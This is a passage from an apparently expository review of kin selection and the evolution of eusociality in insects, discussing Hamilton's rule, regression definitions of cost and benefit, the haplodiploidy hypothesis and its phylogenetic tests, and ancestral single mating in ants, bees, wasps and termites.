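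Near the cooperator, relatedness falls by almost the same amount with each step along the ring. When deaths come first, the cooperator loses c to the individuals two sites away, which compete with it for the sites in between. Its two neighbours together gain b/2 at the expense of individuals two steps further out. Both transfers cover two steps, so selection favours cooperation if b/2 exceeds c. The other half of the benefit cancels out because the two neighbours, both of which the cooperator has helped, compete with each other for its site when it dies.

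When births come first, each neighbour gains b from the help, half at the expense of the cooperator and half at the expense of the individual two sites away. These two are, on average, as related to the cooperator as the neighbour is, so the benefit cancels out and only the cost remains. With b = 3 and c = 1 on a ring of 100, the effects weighted by relatedness add up to about +0.06 when deaths come first and −0.12 when births come first.

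Inclusive fitness therefore gives the right answer for both rings, and Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson derived the same condition from it for the death-birth ring. They objected that the inclusive fitness calculation involves seven individuals although the cooperator interacts with only two. The objection is a useful warning for field biologists, but it gives Nowak and colleagues' method no advantage, since they also wrote that the two approaches require the same measurements wherever both work.

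The example shows that relatedness and benefit can depend on the same feature of a population. On the ring, offspring that settle beside their parents raise the relatedness between neighbours and also make relatives compete with one another. The same could happen to insects if young queens nested close to their mothers. If the queens flew far away, they would compete mostly with non-relatives, and more of the benefit of helping would remain. Grafen thought the ring too special a case to have great biological significance in itself.

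In living insects, the effect of relatedness on egg-laying by workers depends on what others do. Workers in some species destroy eggs that other workers have laid. Queller (2016), in *Kin Selection and Its Discontents*, describes comparative studies which found that, in colonies with a queen, workers lay more eggs where they are more closely related to their nestmates, not fewer, as one might expect. Closely related workers have less reason to suppress each other's eggs. In colonies without a queen, workers no longer have her eggs to protect, and more of them develop their ovaries in species with low relatedness.

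### When two helpers achieve more than the sum

The benefit of helping may also depend on how many others help. Suppose animals interact in pairs. A helper loses c and its partner gains b, and if both help, each gains an extra d. A fraction p of the population helps.

A helper's partner also helps with probability r + (1 − r)p: with probability r it shares the gene through kinship, and otherwise it is a random member of the population. The partner of a non-helper helps with probability (1 − r)p. A helper is therefore more likely by r to receive b, and it alone can receive d. Selection favours helping if

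rb + d[r + (1 − r)p] > c

With b = 2, c = 1, r = 0.25 and d = 1, the left-hand side is 0.75 when helpers are very rare, so helping dies out. When almost everyone helps, it is 1.5 and helping persists. The threshold is p = 1/3. Two populations with the same relatedness and payoffs can therefore end up in opposite states if they start with different proportions of helpers, as some did in the 2010 model of eusociality. If r rises to 0.5, the left-hand side is 1.5 even when helpers are rare, and helping spreads from any starting point.

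High relatedness can thus matter most at the beginning, when a helper is unlikely to meet another by chance. Synergy can also maintain helping without kinship. If r = 0 and d = 2, selection favours helpers once they make up more than half the population, because each then gains more from the joint effort than it loses by helping.

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson expected synergy to be common in insect colonies, where many tasks need several workers at once. In their example, a task fails unless all three members of a group take part. The benefit then depends on the probability that all three cooperate, which the relatedness of pairs does not determine. One could define relatedness for groups of three, four or five, but would first have to know how many animals the task requires.

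### A rule that fits every population

David Queller proposed two ways to deal with synergy. In 1985 he added a term to Hamilton's rule, much like the d term above. In 1992 he kept the form rb > c but redefined b and c as the results of a regression, a statistical method that fits a straight line to data. Most supporters of inclusive fitness adopted the 1992 version.

Let g be 1 if an individual carries the gene for helping and 0 if it does not, let h be the same for its partner, and let w be the individual's number of offspring. The regression equation is

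w = w₀ − cg + bh + error

The method chooses w₀, b and c to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Relatedness is the covariance of g and h divided by the variance of g, which measures how far carriers tend to have carriers as partners. If parents pass on their genes without bias, it follows that

average w × change in gene frequency = (rb − c) × variance of g

The variance of g cannot be negative, so the gene becomes more common exactly when rb exceeds c. This follows from how the method defines b and c, so it is true whatever caused the differences in offspring number.

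In the synergy example with r = 0.25, the regression gives b = 2.2 and c = 0.8 when helpers are rare, so rb is 0.55, less than c, and helping declines. When helpers are common, b = 2.8 and c = 0.2, so rb is 0.7, more than c, and helping spreads. Comparing rb with c gives the right direction both times, but b and c have changed even though each act of helping has the same effects. They also change with relatedness: if r were 0.5 and helpers were rare, b would be 2.33 and c would be 0.67. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011) made this objection to their critics in *Nowak et al. reply*, writing that such costs and benefits are no longer properties of individuals but depend on the whole population. Régis Ferriere and Richard Michod, who wrote one of the five critical comments, thought that the limitations of inclusive fitness were no reason to discard it.

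Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017) argue in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions* that no observation could contradict the rule. Calculating b and c by regression requires knowing how many offspring each individual had, and these numbers already determine whether the gene became more common. The rule can therefore "predict" only data that one already has.

This charge is correct for the regression form, but it does not apply to a rule with fixed values of b and c. If the effects of helping simply add up, a biologist can measure them in one population and predict what will happen in another with a different r. That prediction could be wrong, as it would be on the ring if the biologist ignored competition. Van Veelen (2018) explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that people who call the rule completely general and people who call it almost always wrong may be using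 different definitions of cost and benefit. One side takes them from a regression, and the other asks how many offspring each animal would have had if the helper had acted differently.

The second definition is closer to what biologists usually mean by a cause. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, compared the regression cost with the result of a hypothetical experiment on the same action and found that the two differed. They also differ in the synergy example. When helpers are rare, making a random animal help would cost it 1, since its partner would almost never be a helper, but the regression cost is 0.8. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, emphasised that a regression can also make a correlation look like a benefit. For instance, if carriers of a gene preferred to settle beside healthy animals, they would seem to be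 improving their neighbours' health.

Defenders of inclusive fitness need not rely on the regression form. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects do not add up, but defend it as an approximation. Queller considers Hamilton's rule with ordinary family relatedness accurate enough if neither selection nor synergy is too strong. He also argues that a test need not measure every term. The haplodiploid version of the 2010 model has 17 simultaneous equations and dozens of parameters. Nobody will ever estimate all the parameters, but biologists could still test the model's predictions.

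### Van Veelen's nested rules

In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), Matthijs van Veelen, an economist and long-standing critic of the regression form, proposed a way to repair it. He showed that the straight-line equation is one of many that always give the right direction of selection. Each equation produces its own rule, and the simpler rules are special cases of the more complex ones. The table applies three of these rules to the synergy example with r = 0.25.

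| Rule | Condition for helping to spread | Values when helpers are rare | Values when helpers are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social effects | 0 > c | c = 0.25 | c = −0.5 |
| Hamilton's rule | rb > c | b = 2.2, c = 0.8 | b = 2.8, c = 0.2 |
| Hamilton's rule with synergy | rb + d[r + (1 − r)p] > c | b = 2, c = 1, d = 1 | b = 2, c = 1, d = 1 |

All three rules correctly indicate that helping declines when rare and spreads when common. The first rule is always correct even though it leaves out relatives altogether, so being always correct is not enough to justify using rb > c, although supporters of the regression form often defend it that way. Nobody would use the first rule to explain altruism, because its c combines the helper's own loss with everything that carriers gain from their relatives. Van Veelen argues that using rb > c where there is synergy is the same mistake. One should choose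 the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes, which in this example is the third.

With real data, researchers have to use statistical tests to decide which terms belong in the equation. Van Veelen used artificial data on 27,500 parents, each with a genetic score between 0 and 1, to show the danger of leaving a term out. Offspring number depended only on the square of the score, so the true linear effect was zero. A straight-line model estimated the linear effect at 0.98, yet still gave the exact change in the average score. Including an unnecessary term did much less harm. When the true effect was linear, a model that also included the square of the score estimated the square's effect at −0.016, close to its true value of zero.

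"Does Hamilton's rule hold?" is a poor question for field researchers who define b and c by regression, because the answer is always yes. Van Veelen thinks they should ask which version of the rule describes a given behaviour. Benjamin Allen, who co-wrote the 2017 criticism, welcomed the new framework, but he notes in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025) that it does not predict the outcome of selection either, since one must still know the outcome in advance. Its advantage is that its terms can describe the interaction meaningfully.

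One of the paper's reviewers doubted that field biologists could estimate so many parameters. The reviewer wrote that they seldom estimate even the three in the ordinary rule, and more often compare species or populations that differ in relatedness. Van Veelen agreed that his argument may not affect such comparisons much, because higher relatedness makes cooperation more likely under a wide range of conditions. The main evidence on the origins of eusociality comes from such comparisons, so it does not depend on settling the dispute over the regression form.

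### Why the comparison has to be between species

Even when the ordinary rule is accurate, r and b multiply, so the value of rb for a single species cannot meaningfully be divided into a part due to relatedness and a part due to ecology, just as one cannot say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. In species A in the table below, rb is 2, but it would be zero if either r or b were zero.

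| Species | r | b | rb | Does selection favour helping if c = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | No |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | No |

Differences between species have a clear explanation. Species A has helpers and B does not because the benefit (b) is larger in A, while A differs from C only in relatedness (r). If two species differ in both r and b, one can compare the ratio of their r values with the ratio of their b values, since doubling either has the same effect on rb. Differences in cost (c) also need to be considered.

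In such comparisons, b and c must measure reproduction after competition between relatives and be kept separate from synergy. Otherwise a difference in relatedness can look like a difference in benefit, as it did when the regression value of b rose from 2.2 to 2.33.

Researchers also have to measure the variables that might differ. Queller acknowledges that kin selection researchers have emphasised relatedness, partly because it was the most novel part of Hamilton's theory and partly because genetic markers made it the easiest term to estimate. Yet within a simple family, a daughter's average relatedness to an even mix of brothers and sisters lies between 0.25 (all half siblings) and 0.5 (all full siblings). Differences in the mother's mating can therefore change rb by at most a factor of two, whereas b and c have no such fixed limits.

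## Haplodiploid insects and their closely related sisters

In the order Hymenoptera, which contains the ants, bees, wasps and sawflies, females grow from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes. Males grow from unfertilised eggs and have one set, from their mother. Under this system, called haplodiploidy, a female's relatedness to her sisters can be 0.75, while her average relatedness to an even mix of brothers and sisters is at most 0.5. For decades many biologists thought haplodiploidy explained why so many eusocial insects belong to this order.

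### How sisters come to share three quarters of their genes

A male with one set of chromosomes puts the whole set into every sperm, so all his daughters receive identical genes from him. If a female carries a rare gene, she is equally likely to have inherited it from her mother or her father. Her relatedness to another animal is the average chance that the other animal also carries the gene. The table assumes that each mother mates with only one male, who is unrelated to her.

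| Relative | Chance if the gene came from her mother | Chance if it came from her father | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sister | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Brother | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Daughter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Son | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second part of *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964), Hamilton imagined a mother who is still stocking brood cells when her first daughter emerges. Other things being equal, the daughter would do better to stock a cell for another sister than for her own offspring, even if she had an empty nest ready to use. She should leave only when adding to the old nest becomes one and a half times as hard as starting a new one, because her relatedness to a full sister (0.75) is one and a half times her relatedness to a daughter (0.5). This argument became known as the haplodiploidy hypothesis.

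Haplodiploidy also seemed to explain why Hymenoptera have no male workers, because a male is more closely related to his daughters than to his siblings. It seemed to explain why workers in many species lay unfertilised eggs, which become males, because a female is more closely related to her sons than to her brothers. Hamilton gave alternative explanations for both facts. Males rarely care for young even in solitary species, so they had little parental behaviour to redirect toward siblings. Laying male eggs is the easiest way for a worker to reproduce because she need not mate. Bonifacii and colleagues cite a later comparison in which the sex that helps depended on whether brood care or defence was needed, not on the method of sex determination.

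### Why brothers cancel the advantage

Trivers and Hare (1976) pointed out in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects* that a worker who raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers is related to them by an average of (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. She gains from haplodiploidy only if she can direct her help toward sisters.

A female-biased brood is not enough if every nest has the same bias. Suppose each nest raises F females and M males. Males are then scarcer, and each has on average F/M times the reproductive success of a female. Weighting the young by this success as well as by relatedness gives

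siblings: 0.75F + 0.25M × F/M = F

own offspring: 0.5F + 0.5M × F/M = F

If all nests produce the same ratio of females to males, a worker passes on her genes equally well by raising siblings or offspring, whatever that ratio is. Helping has an advantage only if nests with helpers produce a larger share of females than other nests do. In a population with equal numbers of each sex, a worker in a nest that raises three sisters for every brother has an average relatedness to them of 0.625. She would break even by adding four siblings for every five offspring she gave up.

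Trivers and Hare thought workers might achieve this by favouring female larvae, or might replace the queen's sons with their own. A worker would then raise sons (relatedness 0.5) or nephews (0.375) in place of brothers (0.25). They did not think the first workers needed these abilities. If workers acquired them later, helping would be more likely to last when conditions changed.

To find out whether workers favour sisters, Trivers and Hare compared the numbers and dry weights of young queens and males in 21 ant species with one queen per nest. If workers control the investment and the queen lays all the male eggs, the colony should invest three times as much in females as in males. The average ratio was 3.45, and the lowest was 1.57. A gram of female probably takes less energy to produce than a gram of male, but they still put the true ratio near three. This is good evidence that workers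 act on differences in relatedness. But ants evolved workers long ago, so it does not show that these differences led to the first workers. Bonifacii and colleagues remark that haplodiploidy has turned out to explain conflict inside colonies better than it explains cooperation.

Alpedrinha, Gardner and West (2014), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of Eusociality*, modelled both of Trivers and Hare's proposals. When a mutation that lets workers favour sisters first appears, their nests produce more females than the average nest, which makes helping more worthwhile. This advantage disappears as the mutation spreads, because the average nest then has the same bias. The advantage is also smaller if helpers make their nests more productive, because those nests then contribute more to the average. Under the second proposal, workers replace the queen's young with their own, which tended to hinder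 the evolution of helping.

Other theorists have looked for a benefit of haplodiploidy that does not depend on sisters being closely related. Gardner and Ross (2013), in *Haplodiploidy, Sex-Ratio Adjustment, and Eusociality*, suggested that haplodiploid mothers can produce more of whichever sex helps. Members of the more common sex have poorer breeding prospects, so they give up less by helping. According to da Silva, in *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera*, selection on a new gene for altruism is stronger under haplodiploidy because a father passes the gene to all his daughters, which produces more helpers. Quiñones and Pen (2017), in *A unified model of Hymenopteran preadaptations that trigger the evolutionary transition to eusociality*, found that haplodiploidy promotes eusociality in combination with other traits, including lifetime monogamy and mothers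 who adjust the sex ratio. These models show how haplodiploidy may contribute, but the size of its effect depends on ancestral life histories that nobody observed. If any of these effects is strong and general, eusociality should have evolved more often in haplodiploid lineages than in others.

### Exceptions and early tests

When Trivers and Hare wrote, biologists knew of more than 11 origins of eusociality in the Hymenoptera and only one, in the termites, among insects in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes. Biologists later found eusociality in other animals that are not haplodiploid, including an ambrosia beetle, several sponge-dwelling shrimps and mole-rats. Haplodiploidy also often occurs without eusociality. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson noted that no eusocial species were known among some 70,000 species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives, or among 4,000 species of sawflies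 and horntails. They wrote that the association between haplodiploidy and eusociality had fallen below statistical significance, but gave no details of the test.

Such exceptions weaken the hypothesis but do not refute it. Haplodiploidy could make eusociality more likely even if most haplodiploid species remain solitary and some species without it become eusocial. Testing this requires an evolutionary tree, to compare how often eusociality arises with and without haplodiploidy.

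Joshi and Wiens (2023), in *Does haplodiploidy help drive the evolution of insect eusociality?*, tested for an association between haplodiploidy and eusociality using an evolutionary tree of 874 families of insects and their close relatives. Two of their three methods showed an association. The third, a regression, showed one only when they treated termites and aphids as non-eusocial. Suresh and Linksvayer (2025), in *Eusociality evolved at a much higher rate in haplodiploid insects*, used a tree of species and estimated that the change from solitary to eusocial life was 15 to 100 times as frequent in haplodiploid lineages as in other lineages.

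### Many origins in one order

Bonifacii and colleagues think the earlier positive results came from counting the Hymenoptera too many times. The table breaks down the origins of eusociality they inferred from 5,678 species.

| Definition of eusociality | Hymenoptera | Other haplodiploid insects | Insects with ordinary sex determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Castes fixed before maturity | 12 | 3 | 4 |
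| Superorganisms | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the haplodiploid origins of eusociality are in the Hymenoptera, but haplodiploidy evolved only once there, in the ancestor of the whole order. Its descendants inherited haplodiploidy along with whatever else that ancestor passed on. Nine origins of eusociality among them are good evidence that something about the order favours eusociality, but they don't show that haplodiploidy is the cause. Treating them as nine independent tests is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. It is like spreading fertiliser on one field and counting every plant as a separate trial, when the field may have had better soil. Joshi and Wiens had acknowledged that their own results might suffer from pseudoreplication.

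An independent test therefore needs a separate origin of haplodiploidy. Bonifacii and colleagues inferred ten such origins across the insects. They also classed as haplodiploid those species in which males inherit their father's chromosomes but later discard them. They paired each haplodiploid group with a related group that has ordinary sex determination, and compared the proportions of eusocial species. The Hymenoptera, paired with butterflies and moths, counted as one comparison. The other pairs included thrips with free-living aphids, and whiteflies with jumping plant lice.

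Eusociality was more common in the haplodiploid group in three pairs and less common in one, and the other six pairs showed no difference. If haplodiploidy had no effect, chance alone would produce at least three such pairs out of the four unequal ones about 31% of the time. Bonifacii and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with other plausible partners for the haplodiploid groups and never found a significant result. Under a stricter definition of haplodiploidy, which requires males to grow from unfertilised eggs, there were five pairs. Eusociality was more common in the haplodiploid group in three of them, and the other two showed no difference.

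These numbers are too small to exclude a real effect. Even if all four unequal pairs had favoured haplodiploidy, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 16 (6.25%), above the usual 5% threshold. Bonifacii and colleagues calculate that if the true ratio were three to one, they would need about 30 informative transitions for an 80% chance of detecting it. This part of their study shows only that the evidence for haplodiploidy is weak, although they call the study a "decisive negative test".

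### Regressions and hidden causes

Bonifacii and colleagues also ran three kinds of regression that use the whole tree and account for shared ancestry in different ways. One, devised by Grafen, limits the evidence to the number of independent evolutionary events. Another reduces the influence of unusual lineages. None showed a significant effect under any definition. In the main analysis, which used the broad definition of eusociality and the inclusive definition of haplodiploidy, the p-values were between 0.90 and 0.94. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there is no real effect.) The lowest p-value for any combination of definitions was 0.14, for the broad definition of eusociality and the stricter definition of haplodiploidy.

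The third kind, a logistic regression, is less reassuring than the other two. Joshi and Wiens had used the same method and found that it would still have given a significant result if the Hymenoptera had been almost the only eusocial insects. They found no association because of the termites and aphids, not because the method protects against pseudoreplication.

The last approach, a hidden-state model, allows for eusociality to evolve quickly in some parts of the tree and slowly in others because of a factor that nobody has measured. Bonifacii and colleagues compared models with and without such a factor, and with and without an effect of haplodiploidy. The table shows each model's share of the statistical support. "Strict" haplodiploidy again means that males grow from unfertilised eggs.

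| Eusociality | Haplodiploidy | Hidden factor only | Hidden factor and haplodiploidy | No hidden factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Inclusive | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Broad | Strict | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Fixed castes | Inclusive | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Fixed castes | Strict | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Superorganisms | Inclusive | 62% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Superorganisms | Strict | 39% | 0% | 61%, split between two models |

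The model with only a hidden factor ranked first in five of the six combinations. The exception was the combination of fixed castes and strict haplodiploidy, for which the data strongly favoured a model in which haplodiploidy matters. Bonifacii and colleagues suspect that errors in scoring fixed castes produced this result. Hidden-state models reduce pseudoreplication but do not eliminate it.

They checked this by randomly changing the classification of 10% of the species in groups whose social behaviour varies or is uncertain. Across 25 such datasets for each definition of haplodiploidy, the regressions never became significant. The hidden-state results for fixed castes were unstable, and no outcome was consistently favoured under either definition. The exception is therefore weak support for the hypothesis, but the instability also weakens the 86% result against it.

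The table gives much stronger evidence for a hidden factor than against haplodiploidy. Under the broad definition of eusociality, models without a hidden factor had almost no support, which undermines the earlier studies that left it out. Among models that include one, those with and without haplodiploidy can have similar support, as in the second row (53% and 47%). A modest effect of haplodiploidy remains possible, but an effect as large as the 15- to 100-fold difference has lost most of its support.

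### Relatedness without haplodiploidy

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson treated the decline of the haplodiploidy hypothesis as the first of several setbacks for the idea that relatedness drives eusociality. Foster and colleagues had already replied to Wilson that the hypothesis was only one application of kin selection, and that kin selection could be valid without it. They were right about the theory, because haplodiploidy does not raise a daughter's average relatedness to a brood with equal numbers of sisters and brothers, so Hamilton's rule gives no general reason to expect more eusociality in haplodiploid insects.

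The failure of the haplodiploidy hypothesis removes one supposed source of unusually high relatedness, and with it the simplest argument that relatedness explains why the Hymenoptera have so many eusocial lineages. It does not show that helpers can evolve among non-relatives. If a mother mates with only one male, her young are close kin with or without haplodiploidy.

Bonifacii and colleagues suggest three other reasons why eusociality evolved many times in the Hymenoptera: parental care, monogamy and a powerful sting for defending the group. Care and the sting would increase the benefit of helping, while monogamy would increase relatedness. They did not test any of the three, and a trait that evolved only once in the order would present the same problem as haplodiploidy. Mating habits are easier to test because they differ between species within the Hymenoptera.

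## Ancestral single mating in ants, bees, wasps and termites

Under lifetime monogamy, a daughter is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, so relatedness cancels out of Hamilton's rule and selection favors helping whenever b exceeds c. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma based a theory of the origin of worker castes on this equal relatedness. In *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (2009), he wrote that all the available evidence indicated that permanently sterile castes had arisen only where offspring lived with parents who had paired for life. In his theory, the advantage of helping could be very small, provided that it lasted through the lives of whole cohorts of helpers.

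Pairing for life matters because a mother who changed mates between broods would leave her older daughters raising half siblings. In termites, the king and queen stay together. A male ant, bee or wasp usually dies soon after mating, but the queen stores his sperm and uses it for the rest of her life.

### The cost of more fathers

Suppose a mother has k mates who each father an equal share of her young. Two of her daughters have the same father with probability 1/k. In ants, bees and wasps, a daughter's relatedness to her sisters is then 1/4 + 1/(2k), while her relatedness to her brothers is always 1/4. For an even mix of sisters and brothers the average is

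1/4 + 1/(4k)

The average is the same in termites and other animals with ordinary sex determination. A daughter is related to her own offspring by 0.5, so she should help only if b/c exceeds 2k/(k + 1).

| Mates (k) | Relatedness to sisters (haplodiploid) | Average relatedness to siblings | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
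| 5 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| Very many | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |

A mother's second mate alone causes half of the loss of relatedness that multiple mating can produce. Whether this prevents helping depends on how productive the first helpers were. If they added 1.2 siblings for every offspring they gave up, helping could evolve with one father but not with two. The daughter in Field's first example, who adds five siblings and gives up 2.5 offspring, should help however many mates her mother has. The argument that eusociality required single mating therefore assumes that the first helpers were only slightly better at raising siblings than at raising their own young. This seems realistic for the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* finds that, at the productivity measured in this species, eusociality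 could have spread only under single mating.

### The mating records of 267 species

Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, collected data on the number of mates per female in 267 species of eusocial ants, bees and wasps. They counted nine independent origins of eusociality in these insects and had data for all but one, the allodapine bees. In most species females mate once. In about a quarter, some females mate more than once, but the effective number of mates, which allows for males fathering unequal shares of the young, stays below two. Higher effective numbers occur in nine groups, including honeybees.

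The researchers placed the species on an evolutionary tree and used maximum likelihood, a statistical method, to find which ancestral mating habit best explains the pattern among living species. In all eight lineages, it was single mating. The table also shows whether workers can still mate, which matters for a second test.

| Lineage | P-value against single mating in the ancestor | Can workers mate? |
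|---|---|---|
| Sphecid wasps | below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Sweat bees, *Augochlorella* and *Augochlora* | 0.001 | Yes |
| Sweat bees, *Halictus* | 0.001 | Yes |
| Sweat bees, *Lasioglossum* | 0.003 | Yes |
| Hover wasps | 0.003 | Yes |
| Honeybees, bumblebees and stingless bees | 0.015 | No |
| Ants | 0.034 | In some species |
| Paper wasps, yellowjackets and hornets | 0.043 | In paper wasps only |

Some of the eight results are less informative than others. The result for sphecid wasps rests on a single living species, the only eusocial one in that group. Ants had the most changes in mating habits, which makes their ancestor harder to reconstruct. Still, the results for every lineage support ancestral single mating, and the reconstruction rejected an ancestor with more than two effective mates even more firmly (P below 0.001 in every lineage).

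Several queens laying eggs in the same nest would also have reduced relatedness, so Hughes and colleagues looked at the number of egg layers. They inferred that ancestral colonies had only one egg layer at a time, except in the *Lasioglossum* sweat bees, whose ancestral state remained uncertain.

For termites and other eusocial animals, the study only summarized earlier work and did not reconstruct ancestral mating. Termite queens generally have one mate, though a few species have a low level of multiple mating. Single mating is also usual in eusocial thrips and sponge-dwelling shrimps. Mole-rats are a partial exception, since some females have more than one mate.

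The second test checked kin selection theory's prediction that multiple mating should normally evolve only after workers have lost the ability to mate. A worker that can no longer mate cannot found a normal colony of her own, so she gives up little by staying even if her siblings have several fathers. Across the tree, multiple mating was less common in species whose workers could still mate (P = 0.007), and no species with more than two effective mates had workers that could mate. In the three lineages where some workers cannot mate, workers lost the ability before multiple mating evolved or at about the same time.

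Colony size is another possible explanation for this second result. In her Oxford thesis, *The Evolution of Cooperation and Division of Labour in Insects*, Juliet Turner found that ant species whose queens have more mates also have a greater size difference between queens and workers. But the number of mates was much more strongly associated with colony size, which probably accounts for the link. Large colonies may favour both specialised workers and queens with several mates, so multiple mating could evolve late for reasons that have little to do with the workers' alternatives.

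### The missing solitary species

Wilson objected to the first test as soon as it appeared. He told Scientific American, in *Monogamy Is Responsible for the Evolution of Bees*, that the study lacked data on many lineages that had not become eusocial and that multiple mating in eusocial insects has explanations unrelated to kin selection.

Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015) used haplodiploidy to illustrate the problem in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*. All eight lineages also had haplodiploid ancestors, but this doesn't show whether haplodiploidy helped, because every ant, bee and wasp is haplodiploid. Similarly, single mating in the ancestors of eusocial species is unsurprising if most solitary species in the order also mate once, as appears to be the case.

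The strength of this evidence that single mating favours eusociality depends on the proportion of solitary lineages that mated once, which the study did not measure. If 90% of solitary lineages mated once and eusociality arose in eight of them regardless of mating, all eight would have singly mating ancestors 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If only half mated once, this would happen 0.4% of the time. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not determine whether single mating was already present in the solitary ancestors or evolved together with eusociality.

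In a 2014 paper on ant life cycles, Wilson and Nowak argued that natural selection can explain the prevalence of single mating at the origin of eusociality without reference to relatedness. One possibility is that a solitary female lays few eggs and may need only one male's sperm, while further matings could take time and expose her to predators. If so, the first workers would have had full siblings because their mothers mated as solitary females did. Their relatedness would still have counted in Hamilton's rule, which depends on how closely related the siblings are, not on why their mother mated once.

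In birds and mammals, cooperative breeding is associated with less promiscuity. The comparisons showing this include species without helpers, so they avoid the problem of the missing solitary species. However, nearly all the helpers can breed later, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about insect workers.

Defenders of the monogamy argument also claim that eusociality evolved only in full-sibling families, and the missing species matter less to this claim. In *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality* (2011), Boomsma, Beekman and colleagues replied to Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson that they had overlooked this robust observation. Boomsma considers lifetime monogamy necessary but not sufficient for eusociality, so his view is compatible with the existence of solitary species whose females mate once, and with Nowak and Allen's point about species with equal relatedness. An origin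 of eusociality in families with several fathers would be a counterexample, and the reconstruction found none. But if such families were rare among solitary insects, there were few opportunities for a counterexample to arise.

### Staying with a mother or joining a sister

How a group forms also affects relatedness. A daughter who stays with her mother can raise siblings, whereas a female who joins others of her own generation raises their offspring, who are at best her nieces and nephews. In ants, bees and wasps, a female's relatedness to a full sister's daughter is 0.375, compared with 0.5 to her own daughter. If relatedness matters, helpers should give up reproduction more often in groups of mothers and daughters.

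Turner tested this with records from 582 species: 439 ants, 98 wasps and 45 bees. Turner measured lost reproduction by whether helpers still mate under natural conditions. Among 130 bee and wasp species, helpers had stopped mating in 43% of those that form groups of mothers and offspring, but in only 8% of those that form groups of same-generation females.

This difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for shared ancestry. Most of the species whose helpers do not mate belong to a single subfamily, the yellowjackets and hornets, in which all but one species form groups of mothers and offspring. Only six such species were outside this subfamily, three with each kind of group. Counting related species as independent evidence is the same pseudoreplication that inflated the evidence for haplodiploidy. Adding the ants did not help, because all the ant species left in the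 final analysis form groups in the same way, so they provide no contrast.

Turner concluded that the test had too little statistical power, and the estimates were so uncertain that a large effect in either direction remained possible. An earlier study of 17 species by Kern Reeve and Laurent Keller found that reproduction was more unequal in groups of mothers and daughters than in groups of the same generation. Turner recommends that future work measure how unequally females reproduce, which would also capture species where helpers can mate but seldom do. The data on the 582 species therefore add little support for kin selection, though they are not evidence against it.

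### Helpers who inherit the nest

Some theorists have questioned whether single mating favours helping at all. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, simulated populations of 200 solitary females that produced their young in successive batches. If a mother died between batches, her remaining young died too unless another adult was at the nest. A new allele made a daughter stay at the nest so that the young could survive their mother's death. If the mother died, this helper took over the nest and reproduced there herself.

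The table shows how many generations the allele took to reach half the population when nests could have several helpers, mothers produced young in batches of five, and one copy of the allele was enough to make a daughter stay.

| Chance of an adult surviving between batches | One mate | Two mates | Five mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 57 | 37 | 22 |
| 0.75 | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 19 | 16 |

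Mating with several males had two opposite effects, which roughly cancelled out. A mother without the allele was more likely to have at least one mate who carried it, and so more likely to get a helper. But the helper then shared the allele with a smaller proportion of the young she saved. Nest inheritance often decided the outcome, because only daughters with the allele stayed at the nest and could take it over. When adult survival was low, helping spread faster under single mating.

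Helping spread under all three mating habits in the table, and the number of mates affected only how fast it spread. Kinship was still essential. When Nonacs distributed helpers among nests at random, the allele for helping never reached half the population at any level of survival.

Lutz Fromhage and Hanna Kokko published an almost identical model in the same year and found that single mating does promote helping. Nonacs (2019), in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role*, traces the disagreement to one assumption. In Fromhage and Kokko's model the whole group dies with the mother, so a helper can never inherit the nest. The two models agree when both include inheritance or both leave it out. Multiple mating can therefore favour helpers that may later become breeders, as some wasp helpers do. This result does not apply to workers that cannot take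 over a nest.

### Workers who stop laying eggs

Olejarz and colleagues modelled a later step, in which workers already live in a colony and cannot mate but can lay male eggs. They asked whether a mutant allele that stops workers from laying could spread.

In this model, a worker's sons compete only with the queen's sons. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, however many times the queen mated. Because these values differ, they do not cancel even when the queen mated only once. For selection to favor sterility, sterile workers must therefore raise the colony's productivity by some minimum amount.

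Let E be the colony's output of young queens and males, and p the share of males that are the queen's sons. The subscripts give the fraction of workers that are sterile. A recessive allele can spread if

one mate: E½/E₀ > (6 + 2p₀)/(5 + 3p₀)

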